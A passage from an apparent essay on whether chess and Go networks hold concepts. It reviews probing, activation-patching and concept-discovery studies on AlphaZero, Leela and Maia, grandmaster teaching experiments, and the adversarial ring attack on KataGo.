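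These results partly support the internal-state view. The network contains information about recognisable features of chess, in a form that its later layers could use. But McGrath and colleagues stress that their method shows only correlation. A probe for "White can capture the queen" might be detecting something that merely tends to accompany that situation. Information that probes can read also may not matter to the network. For example, probes could read Stockfish's term for imbalance, which concerns the mix of pieces each side has, in early layers but not in the last one. The term contributed almost nothing to predicting the network's forecast.

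Researchers could test whether a network uses a concept by changing that concept alone and seeing what happens, but this is hard to do on the board. As McGrath and colleagues point out, moving a piece to make a queen safe may also put a king in check and change many other things. Researchers can edit the network's activations instead, although this may put it into a state that no real position would produce.

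### Hex: passing the test and wasting the move

An easier way to study whether a program uses a concept is to set it a task that it can pass only by acting on that concept. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) combined such tests with probes to study an AlphaZero-style program that plays Hex. In Hex, two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board.

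Hex players recognise patterns such as the bridge, in which two pieces of one colour have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the owner can connect the pieces by filling the other. The researchers tested seven patterns that help a player to connect and two that show where not to play. The latter two are dead cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them, and captured cells, which a player can make dead.

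For each pattern, the team generated about 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some without. As a control, they moved every cell to a new place, using the same rearrangement for every board. The scrambled boards contained the same information but no longer made sense as Hex. They then subtracted the probe's accuracy on the scrambled boards from its accuracy on the real ones. The probes easily detected two patterns connected with ladders, but they also did well on the scrambled boards. These patterns lie along the edge of the board and can take few forms, so the high accuracy was weak evidence about the network.

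The tests of play gave the program 100 boards per pattern on which it had to use the pattern or lose. By the end of training, it could use all seven helpful patterns to win. It did worse with dead and captured cells. Probes detected these less accurately than the other patterns, and in 25% of the tests the program still played in them, although such moves could not affect the game.

The program may know that these moves are useless and play them anyway. Its training rewarded winning but not winning quickly, so wasting a move isn't penalised once the game is decided. A person who is far ahead may also play a pointless move knowing that it is pointless. Lovering and colleagues describe the program as sometimes "either blind or agnostic", and their tests don't distinguish between the two.

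The program's play began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. Tree search probably found the right moves first, and the network learned the patterns later, as it was trained to match the search. For a while, then, the whole program could handle a bridge although its network hardly represented one. On the skilled-play view, the program already had the concept at that stage, whereas on the internal-state view the network acquired it only later. The study doesn't show that the patterns in the network cause the moves, because the researchers never altered an activation to see whether a correct move would disappear.

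### Activation patching

Activation patching is a way of making that alteration without inventing unnatural activations. The researcher borrows them from another position:

1. Choose a position in which the network finds the best move. This is the clean position.
2. Make a corrupted version with a small change, such as one piece more or less, so that the move is no longer best.
3. Run the network on the corrupted position and save its activations.
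4. Run it again on the clean position, but at one chosen place in the network replace the activations with the saved ones.
5. Let the remaining layers finish their work, and see how much less probable the original move has become.

If the probability falls sharply, the replaced activations carried information that the network needed for its choice. If the probability doesn't change, either the activations carried nothing relevant or the network had the same information elsewhere.

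Researchers usually measure the change in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the move. A drop of 1.88 in log odds lowers a probability of 50% to 13%.

### Moves that the network expects to make later

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues applied this method to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. They switched off its search and studied the policy network alone. This network is a transformer, the type used in language models, with 15 layers and about 109 million weights. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads carry information between squares.

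The researchers wanted to know whether the network computes its own later moves or only matches positions to familiar ones. In one example, White puts a knight on g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. In the starting position, h4 stands out only if one thinks ahead.

They began with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a weaker one did not. They also chose corruptions that greatly affected the strong network but hardly affected the weak one. In layer 10, patching the square where the player's next move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88. Among the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle, even the one with the largest effect lowered them by an average of only 0.55.

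One attention head, labelled L12H12, often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. Cutting that single connection, one of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. A probe could also predict the player's next move with 92% accuracy.

This is much stronger evidence for the internal-state view than a probe alone, because the state that represents the later move helps cause the present one. But the puzzles were far from typical. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because the player had sacrificed a piece there. The effects were weaker in the other 17%. Jenner and colleagues claim only that the network looks ahead in some positions.

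Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the same network looks further ahead. Patching showed effects from the fifth move, counting both players' moves, and some from the seventh, which seems to be near the limit. The network also takes more than one continuation into account. When Cruz disturbed the squares that mattered to one of two good lines, the network often switched to the other.

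However, the mechanism varied with the type of puzzle. L12H12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player's next move went elsewhere. When all three moves landed on the same square, other heads mattered more, and when they landed on three different squares, no single head stood out. Davies's criterion for tacit knowledge requires one cause behind all the cases that a rule covers. By that standard, Leela's network has several partly separate abilities to look ahead rather than one. But L12H12 contributes to the third, fifth and seventh moves alike, so the network lies somewhere between Hub and Patchwork.

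Cruz's results also illustrate how a network can contain information without necessarily using it. Probes could read the opponent's expected replies from the activations, but patching gave no clear sign that the network relied on them directly. It may use them indirectly, in a way that patching one square at a time doesn't detect.

### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

A network can even compute the right move at an intermediate layer and then play a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2026) showed this in Leela with the logit lens. This technique skips the remaining layers and feeds an intermediate layer's activations into the part of the network that outputs moves, which reveals what the network would play if it stopped there.

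In 8,648 puzzles, called forgotten puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first in some intermediate layer but not in its final output. In 87% of them the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. Yet in 97% its value output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move it chose.

To test whether looking ahead had failed in these positions, the researchers repeated the experiments of Jenner's team. They found much the same pattern as in solved puzzles. The square of the later move still had an unusually large influence, and cutting the connection in L12H12 still made the correct move less likely. Probes identified the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Part of that gap may come from the puzzles themselves, since probes on an untrained network also did worse on the forgotten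 ones.

They then measured which Stockfish concepts the moves favoured at each layer. For every legal move, they calculated how much it would change a concept's score, then averaged these changes, weighted by each move's probability. If a move with 70% probability improves king safety by 20 points and another with 30% probability worsens it by 10, the average is 14 − 3 = 11. Late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

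To test whether this caution caused the forgetting, the team pushed the activations in the opposite direction. The most effective change reduced the emphasis on the opponent's threats near the end of the network. It recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles and raised the share solved in an ordinary set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.4%. Pushing in random directions helped far less. But the change also solved about a third of the puzzles that the network had not solved at any layer, so it must do more than stop the network from discarding answers. It also made the network fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved.

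The caution is useful in general. A player that used the moves from the second-to-last layer had a rating of 1,670 in the team's tournament, compared with 2,268 for the full network. But the training doesn't favour it in these positions. When the researchers ran the search that supplies the network's training targets, it put an average of 93% of its visits on the correct move.

On the internal-state view, a concept can therefore guide play without deciding it. Leela's state for the later move raises the probability of the sacrifice, but something else lowers it by more. A human player may also see a sacrifice and be too afraid to play it. So a researcher who has described one mechanism correctly will still sometimes be wrong when predicting the network's moves from it alone.

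The finding is a bigger problem for anyone who judges the network by its play alone. Its moves would suggest that it had missed the combination. But when it can also search, it finds many of these solutions, so the judgment would depend on how long it was allowed to search.

### Why one network hesitated over checkmate

In all these experiments, the researchers chose beforehand what to look for. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (April 2026), Lin, Jin and colleagues studied BT4, a newer Leela network. They tried to break down the whole computation behind a move without choosing the concepts in advance.

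Single units in such a network usually respond to many unrelated things. The team therefore trained substitutes that imitate each part of the network using a large stock of simpler elements, called features, only 30 of which can be active on any square. They interpreted each feature by looking at the squares where it was most active, and checked some interpretations against written rules. One feature, for example, responded to every opposing knight and to nothing else. Three chess players rated how consistently features and ordinary units responded, without knowing which they were rating. The two kinds of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73 out of 5, and ordinary units averaged 2.05.

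The main example is a position in which White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The mate works because a white bishop on d3 protects the queen, and because Black's rook on f7 can't reach h7 past its own knight. BT4 finds 99.6% of such mates without search, but here it gave this one a probability of only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture at 35.8%. The team changed features inside the network and recorded what happened to the mating move:

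| Change | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Cut the links that carry the bishop's control of h7 | 23.4% |
| Subtract the bishop features at double strength | 0.7% |
| Mark h7 as a square that Black's rook protects | 9.3% |
| Remove the feature for White's pawn on g2 | 90.6% |

The rook experiment comes closest to what the internal-state view requires. The team copied the activation of a feature that marks squares protected by an enemy rook from the knight's square to h7. The mating move became less likely, as it should if the rook protected the pawn there. Later features for attacks around h7 also weakened or switched off. A single state therefore had several suitable effects, unlike the state of an automatic door's sensor.

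The pawn on g2 was unexpectedly important, since it has nothing to do with the mate. Taking the pawn itself off the board raised the probability to 91.7%, almost the same effect as removing its feature. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gives too much weight to defence in this position, much as Sandmann's team found in another Leela network.

The rule held 99.3% of the times the rook feature was active, but the feature was active in only 23.8% of the cases the rule covers. The team suspects that the network makes finer distinctions than the rule. If so, several features together represent a rook's protection, and the experiment changed only one of them. A defender of the internal-state view would want to know whether the others have the same effects.

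The researchers also compared the hundred most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. On average, only 7% of the features in the two sets combined belonged to both, and only 1.6% when the network strongly favoured one move. The overlap expected by chance was 0.17%, so the two assessments have something in common, but the network seems to make them largely in parallel.

This work explains only part of the network. The substitutes account for more than 60% of the variation in the output of each part they imitate, which doesn't mean they explain 60% of the network's moves. Many features have no clear interpretation, and the detailed account of cause and effect rests on a handful of positions. For the internal-state view, a few well-tested features are enough to show that some concepts exist, but not that the rest of the network's skill consists of anything similar.

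### The same weights at different levels of skill

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, September 2026) gives a reason to be careful about the common practice of describing a concept as either in the weights or not. The study uses Maia-3, a network trained to imitate human players of different strengths. Given a position and an Elo rating, the network predicts what a player of that rating would do. The weights stay the same when the rating changes.

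Litman studied forks in which one piece attacks the king and the queen at the same time, so that the opponent has to save the king and loses the queen. He switched off each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much the network's score for the forking move changed. From this he calculated the average depth at which the heads do their work:

average depth = sum of (layer × effect) / sum of effects

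If a head in layer 2 has an effect of 2 and a head in layer 5 has an effect of 1, the average depth is (4 + 5) / 3 = 3.

As the rating rose from 700 to 2,500, the average depth for forks increased at every step, by a total of 0.52 to 0.55 layers for pawns, bishops and rooks, and 0.88 for knights. These shifts are noticeable because only eight layers have attention heads. A head in layer 2 contributed about the same at all ratings and for all four pieces. Two deeper heads became four to eight times as influential for knight forks, and at 2,500 they accounted for 30% of the combined effect of all the heads. One of them connects squares a knight's move apart, often linking a valuable piece to a square from which a knight could attack it and another piece at once.

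Better play doesn't fully explain the shift. Quiet moves also depended on deeper heads at higher ratings, and so did blunders, even though the network became less likely to choose them. Knight forks differ in the size of the change. The 30% is a share of the heads' influence on one kind of move, and it excludes the layers' other components.

If the deeper heads do represent knight forks, the network contains that representation at every rating but uses it much less when imitating a beginner. An examiner who tested only the beginner's setting might conclude that the network barely had the concept. The internal-state view can account for this, since on that view what matters is what a state would do in suitable circumstances, but those circumstances have to include the requested rating. The results also suggest that the network has no single concept of a fork. There seems to be a shared early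 contribution and then something more specialised for knights, whereas a chess teacher would explain all forks in the same way.

### Causes and reasons

Someone who thinks that concepts must be statable can accept all of these findings. BT4 never gives "the rook protects h7" as a reason, and nobody can get it to withdraw that reason by pointing out that a knight is in the way. The researchers put the feature into words and would have to defend the description.

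Patching can't answer this objection, because it reveals only causes. It does show that some of these states are more than labels in Brandom's sense, since the rook feature changes how later layers treat checks, attacks and the choice of move. If Brandom still denied that BT4 has the concept of a protected square, he would have to argue that it lacks the concept because it can't take part in a conversation.

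The experiments also weaken the complaint that programs of this kind can only show people moves without the reasons for them. For at least one position, Lin's team can say that BT4 hesitated over a checkmate because of the pawn in front of White's king, since the hesitation disappears when they remove the feature for that pawn.

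## Whether people can learn concepts found only in the network

Chess players already had words for most of what these experiments found, such as a knight fork or a square that a rook protects. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, first released in October 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lack. Their main example of knowledge that people lack is AlphaGo's move 37. They then tried to teach the concepts they found to four of the world's best chess players. If the teaching worked, AlphaZero has some concepts even on the view that a concept must be teachable to people.

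### A concept as something one player can pass to another

Schut and colleagues define a concept as "a unit of knowledge", knowledge because it helps with some task and a unit because it contains nothing irrelevant. For example, someone who has the concept of a beak can use it to recognize the beaks of birds they have never seen. To make the definition measurable, the team required that one agent be able to pass the concept to a second agent, and that this help the second agent with a task.

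The second agent can be another network, so this requirement is weaker than the demand that people learn the concept. It also doesn't involve words. The team assumed that each concept corresponds to a vector, so they could have missed concepts that a network stores in a more complicated way. They looked only for concepts that lead to a plan lasting several moves. In one of their positions, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's king, and most players would continue the attack. AlphaZero withdraws the queen and regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep White's advantage.

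### Finding a vector that nobody has named

Training a probe requires labelled examples, and nobody can label examples of an unknown concept, so Schut's team used AlphaZero's search instead. They began with positions from AlphaZero's own games in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. The difference probably came from something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

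In each position, the search chose one line of play and rejected others. If AlphaZero chose its line because it contained more of some concept, the activations along that line should point further in the concept's direction than those along the rejected lines. The team therefore looked for the vector **v** that solves this problem:

minimise ‖**v**‖₁ so that **v** · **z**⁺(t) ≥ **v** · **z**⁻(t, j) for every t and j

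Here **z**⁺(t) is the list of activations in one layer after t moves of the chosen line, and **z**⁻(t, j) is the list at the same depth in a rejected line that branched off after j moves. ‖**v**‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. Keeping this sum small tends to make most entries zero, so the vector uses few activations. If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. The problem is convex, so a computer can reliably find the solution with the smallest sum.

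A vector of zeros satisfies every inequality in the formula as written, but it is useless as an answer. The formula therefore needs a further condition, such as a minimum gap between the two sides. Suppose the gap must be at least 1 and the layer has only three activations. After one move, the chosen line gives (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) and the rejected line gives (0.4, 0.2, 0.7), a difference of (0.5, 0, −0.2). After two moves, the difference is (0.6, 0.1, 0.1). The smallest solution is **v** = (2, 0, 0), which produces gaps of 1.0 and 1.2.

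Each of the two layers the team searched has 16,384 activations, and one position supplies relatively few inequalities, so it is easy to find a vector that fits that position but no others. Many other vectors will represent concepts that people already have.

### Two filters

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each vector, the team found further positions, called prototypes, in which the same inequalities held. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The team trained it on some of them to match the finished program's move probabilities, then tested it on the rest.

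As a control, the team also trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student learned to handle a concept's positions faster from the prototypes. For the concepts the team plots, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training. This filter, which also required a student that lacked the concept, removed 97.6% of the candidates.

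The student in those plots was AlphaZero at step 16,000 of its training, a version that, in Kramnik's assessment, had only a crude understanding of material. A lesson that helps such a student might be obvious to a grandmaster, so the team also needed to filter for novelty.

They ran AlphaZero's network on positions from its own games and from games between grandmasters, and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 and the human games 7,857. At least 412 of AlphaZero's directions therefore lie outside anything in the human sample. Each concept vector then received a score:

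novelty = error when rebuilding **v** from k human directions − error when rebuilding **v** from k AlphaZero directions

The team kept a vector only if the score was positive for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 in every 1,000 of the original vectors passed both filters. The paper gives the percentages removed but not the total number of vectors. The team presented thirteen concepts to the grandmasters.

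The novelty score is based on how AlphaZero's network represents the games people play, so it could count as new an idea that a grandmaster knows but rarely gets the chance to use. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty to people is partly a matter of judgement, because almost any new idea in chess resembles some older one. The test is better evidence that a concept is unusual in human play than that nobody knows it.

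### Four grandmasters

The blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* names the pupils as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four are current or former holders of world championship titles. Each studied a different set of three or four concepts, in three phases:

1. The player tried to solve about four puzzles for each concept, and wrote down their thoughts.
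2. The player saw the same puzzles again, with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations from its search.
3. The player tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

The team randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
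|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The paper keeps the players' scores anonymous. It gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would be right if there had been 16 puzzles both times.

The players called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", and one described a move as "something new". They also found the positions hard. One comment was "very complicated—not easy to understand what to do", and another, written after the player had seen AlphaZero's solution, was "very nice idea which is hard to spot".

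### A bishop that takes a detour

In one puzzle, White must choose its ninth move. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural move that brings out a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5, where Black can attack it by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, the grandmaster's square. White seems to have achieved nothing except making a black pawn move one square.

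But the pawn's new position weakens the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. White is better after this sacrifice if the pawn is on h6, but losing if it is still on h7. White goes on developing pieces after the sacrifice, with no immediate checkmate.

Players have long known about provoking a weakness and about sacrificing a queen, but provoking a weakness to make a queen sacrifice work as a long-term investment seemed new. The blogger doubts that the grandmaster lacked any concept here. He thinks people often see an idea but reject it because they miss a critical move when calculating. If so, AlphaZero found the bishop move because it calculates better, and showing a grandmaster the answer would teach them little they could use elsewhere.

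### What the grandmasters may have learned

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, since very few people play at this level. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which they call statistically significant. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If each concept counts as one observation, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.32, so the size of the gain is much less certain than they report. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

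The study's biggest weakness is that it had no control group. Players may do better on a second set of puzzles because they have got used to the format. They may also have learned only that the answers tend to be surprising. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but think top players are less open to it because they routinely look for unusual ideas. That is a reasonable reply, though the player who went from none to five may have needed a reminder to look for them. At least one player, Kramnik, already knew AlphaZero's style because he had worked with DeepMind on it.

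The concept applied in every puzzle in the final test, so the test would not have penalized a player who always chose the quiet, odd-looking move. A better test would mix in similar positions where the natural move is best, because someone who had grasped the concept should be able to tell the two kinds apart.

It is also unclear what idea the players were supposed to grasp. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, often by improving piece placement. Much strong chess fits that description. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice that opens up the position near White's own king. The researchers concede that it may not be obvious what the two puzzles have in common. They compared the concept's vector with vectors for known concepts and found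 links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but these links narrow down the concept only a little.

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first and two of the four new ones later. They could have solved those two by working out each position separately, without noticing any connection between them. But they could also have learned the concept without a verbal description of it. Chess coaches often teach a theme by giving pupils a series of puzzles, and the pupils improve without anyone defining the theme.

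The study also falls somewhere between extracting knowledge from a network and learning from its play. The researchers used activations to choose the puzzles, but the players saw only positions and moves, not the concept vectors. The researchers had extracted a selection of examples. To meet Michie's ultra-strong criterion, they would have to show that people learn more from this selection than from other examples. They made that comparison for the student network, using random positions from AlphaZero's games, but not for people. The fairest comparison would give a second group of grandmasters equally difficult and surprising positions chosen without the vectors.

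### Go players since AlphaGo

Go players have been learning from programs for much longer, and in far greater numbers. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of individual decisions in Go games was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning came out. Decision quality then improved by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

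Many other things could have changed in 2017, so Shin and colleagues compared Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the programs, with their peers outside it. The soldiers' play did not improve significantly, while their peers' play did. This is good evidence that the programs caused the improvement, although military service may also have left the soldiers less time for practice.

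In another study, Shin and colleagues found that players' moves had become more novel, and that this novelty was associated with better decisions. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that the same team found a remarkable increase in new opening play between 2018 and 2021. However, a move can be new to human play because somebody memorised it from a program. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes evidence of such copying. Researchers replayed 300 years of human games and found that people's moves had increasingly matched the choices of a program like AlphaGo Zero, and that agreement had risen steeply since 2017.

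Copying is easiest in the opening, where the same positions recur. A player who has only memorised moves should gain little later, when almost every position is new. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied whole games, so their results are harder to explain by memory. They took about 150 professional games from each four-year period between 1980 and 2026 and measured what they call strategic tension, which is how strongly the fate of one area of the board depends on other areas.

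The measurement uses KataGo's estimate of who will end up owning each point. The researchers place a stone on a random empty point and record which groups and disputed areas become better or worse for each player. After several trials, they assign strong links to areas whose prospects change together, especially if the areas are close. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, a number that grows when many areas depend on one another. For example, two areas joined by a link of strength 1 have a tension of 1, and three areas all joined at that strength have a tension of 2.

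Tension in professional games stayed roughly level from 1980 to 2007. It began to rise after 2008, about eight years before AlphaGo beat Lee, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its old level. Cerioli and colleagues link the start of the rise to early tree-search programs such as Crazy Stone, which appeared around 2006. But professionals were still far stronger than those programs and had little reason to imitate them. A new generation of players, or a different mix of tournaments in the archive, could also explain the early part of the rise. The study has no information about who trained with which program, so its evidence does not fully support its title.

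Better play alone doesn't explain the trend. Among amateurs, tension falls as rank improves, because beginners start many small fights that they can't settle. Modern professionals also haven't copied the programs' most visible habits. The programs in computer tournaments tend to play further from the previous move and touch enemy stones less often, while professionals have shifted slightly in the opposite direction. However, the number of unsettled areas professionals keep in play at once has moved closer to that of strong programs. If they learned this from programs, they learned something more general than a list of moves. They haven't mastered it, though. In balanced positions, human error rates climb steadily through the late middle game, while those of the tournament programs stay low.

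These players studied the moves that a program recommended, its estimates of who was winning and the continuations it predicted, but extracted nothing from its weights. A player can also try out their own idea and see how the program responds, which they can't do by watching finished games. Schut and colleagues suggest giving grandmasters the same opportunity in future studies. But the player still has to work out why the program responded as it did.

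### A strategy that outlives its inventor

People who learn an idea from a machine may fail to pass it on. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested this with 1,155 people and a puzzle much simpler than Go. Players made ten moves through a network of 12 nodes, and each move either lost them 50 points or earned them up to 400. They could reach the moves worth 400 only by first accepting three losses. Three losses and seven gains of 400 add up to 2,650 points, whereas a player who avoided losses could earn at most 2,000.

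The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines that had learned the puzzle by trial and error. From the second generation on, all the players were people. Each saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched replays of that player's solutions, repeated them, and then played on their own. No player met the same network twice, so memorising a solution did not help.

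In the populations without machines, only one person out of 600 discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 populations with machines, at least one person in the next generation learned it, and nine of the 15 populations kept it to the end. On average, populations with machines scored about 405 points more than those without in the first generation of learners, and 229 more in the last.

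The researchers had designed the puzzle to be hard to discover and easy to pass on. In their pilot experiments, people found simpler strategies without help, and could not learn or pass on strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves. The winning strategy can be explained in one sentence, unlike move 37. So the experiment shows that people can learn a machine's discovery and pass it on, but it provides little evidence about how many of AlphaGo's discoveries they could learn and pass on.

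Between 30% and 50% of the people in each generation of learners wrote that accepting early losses was worthwhile. The next generation never saw these notes, so the strategy spread only through watching and copying. Nobody checked whether the machines internally represented anything like a worthwhile loss. A very short program that takes a loss whenever it can would also beat the cautious strategy on these puzzles, and people could probably have learned the same lesson from it. The learners may have formed the concept themselves from the moves of a machine that lacked it, as Roycroft did with his endgame table.

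## Whether failures on unusual positions show that the concept is missing

Since 2022, people have also learned from a machine how to beat the strongest Go programs. The method works because these programs misjudge a kind of group that a beginner would judge correctly. A sceptic can argue from this as follows:

1. Someone who has the concept of a living group can apply it to any group, whatever its shape.
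2. The programs systematically misjudge groups of one shape.
3. So the programs have something narrower than the concept, which usually gives the same answers.

The argument is most serious for the skilled-play view, because on that view a player with the concept would also do well in positions nobody has tried yet. It is also relevant to Boge's idea of a stand-in that works like a concept in some tasks and fails in others.

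### The ring attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained a second network, the adversary, in much the same way as AlphaZero, except that it played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because the adversary started with random weights, the team trained it first against early versions of KataGo, then against later versions, and then against versions with more search.

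The first adversary beat KataGo, which was playing without search, with a trick that had little to do with Go. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. The team then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new adversary.

This adversary places a few stones that look dead and lets KataGo surround them with a connected ring of stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo has many chances to save the ring, for instance by capturing the stones inside it. In a game that the team analysed in detail, KataGo could have saved its ring until move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In most games, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it loses the ring, often until the last move.

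The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It also won 97% of 1,000 games in which KataGo simulated 4,096 lines per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat any human. Even at 10 million lines per move, which takes over an hour, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary is a poor player that ranked among novices on a public server and lost to a novice on the team.

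Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on the same server, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would beat almost anyone. This is clearer evidence of learning from a machine than the grandmasters' puzzle scores, since Pelrine could describe the method and use it in new games. On the view that concepts must be teachable, the adversary may have had a concept that KataGo lacked, even though novices can beat the adversary.

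### Why KataGo misjudges rings

David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that its network counts the same liberties several times. Information about a group passes from stone to stone, and in a ring it may go round again without any sign that it has returned to its starting point. Suppose a ring of KataGo's stones has six liberties and KataGo needs eight moves to capture the stones around it. The opponent will capture the ring first. If the network counts each liberty twice, it gets twelve and treats the ring as safe.

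To test the effect of the ring, Wang's team compared positions that differed by only one or two stones. Changing the colour of a stone could break the ring without changing whether the group was dead, how many liberties it had or what the best move was. KataGo's evaluation still changed dramatically. In layer 26, two or three channels (sets of activations that cover the whole board) also changed across the entire board. Training KataGo to resist the attack changed the same channels. But nobody altered these channels directly to see whether the evaluation would change, so the changes in them may be a result of the error and not its cause.

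### Three attempts to repair it

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from ring positions he had chosen by hand. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. Within months, the original adversary almost never won. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this repair and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

For one of these, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. For the other, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly relate distant parts of the board. Wu had suggested that KataGo's small filters might lead it to judge groups by a local method that fails for large ones.

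New adversaries beat all three. The table includes results from both teams. "Visits" are the simulated lines the defending program searches per move.

| Defending program | Attack | Visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no repair | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, ring positions in training | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same repair | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% |
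| KataGo, December 2023, same repair | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, same repair | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring with few stones inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones in a position where it would need to take one back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network's input marks the moves that the rule forbids.

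After nine rounds of repairs, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had met in training. The new rings differed in size, position and especially the stones inside them, but people would find them no harder to handle. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the best Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes)" that amateurs easily learn. The changes in layer 26 suggest a slightly different diagnosis, that the network does detect a ring but treats it as a sign of safety.

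### Where matters stand in 2026

The latest KataGo network in Tseng's tests dates from May 2024. KataGo has since moved to transformers, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports stronger analysis with "fewer misreads in complicated fights", but doesn't mention rings. Tseng's transformer failed, which suggests that the new design alone won't solve the problem, though that program had only 563 days of training on one graphics processor, compared with more than 41,000 for the May 2024 network. Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* lists circular groups among the things Go programs still struggle with.

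In a livestream in August 2026, the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said that people could now beat the best programs by pretending to be hopeless at Go, even after giving the programs nine stones (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His remark is some evidence that the weakness persists, but it is not a test of the new networks.

Even the best players need a large advantage to beat KataGo by ordinary means. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, South Korea's top player, won a match against it by two games to one, starting with two extra stones. Shin had five hours per game and KataGo had 20 seconds per move. According to a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin won the second game by choosing an opening that left KataGo less room to catch up, then protecting the lead. Pelrine, a far weaker player than Shin, could give KataGo nine stones and still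 win.

### AlphaGo after move 78

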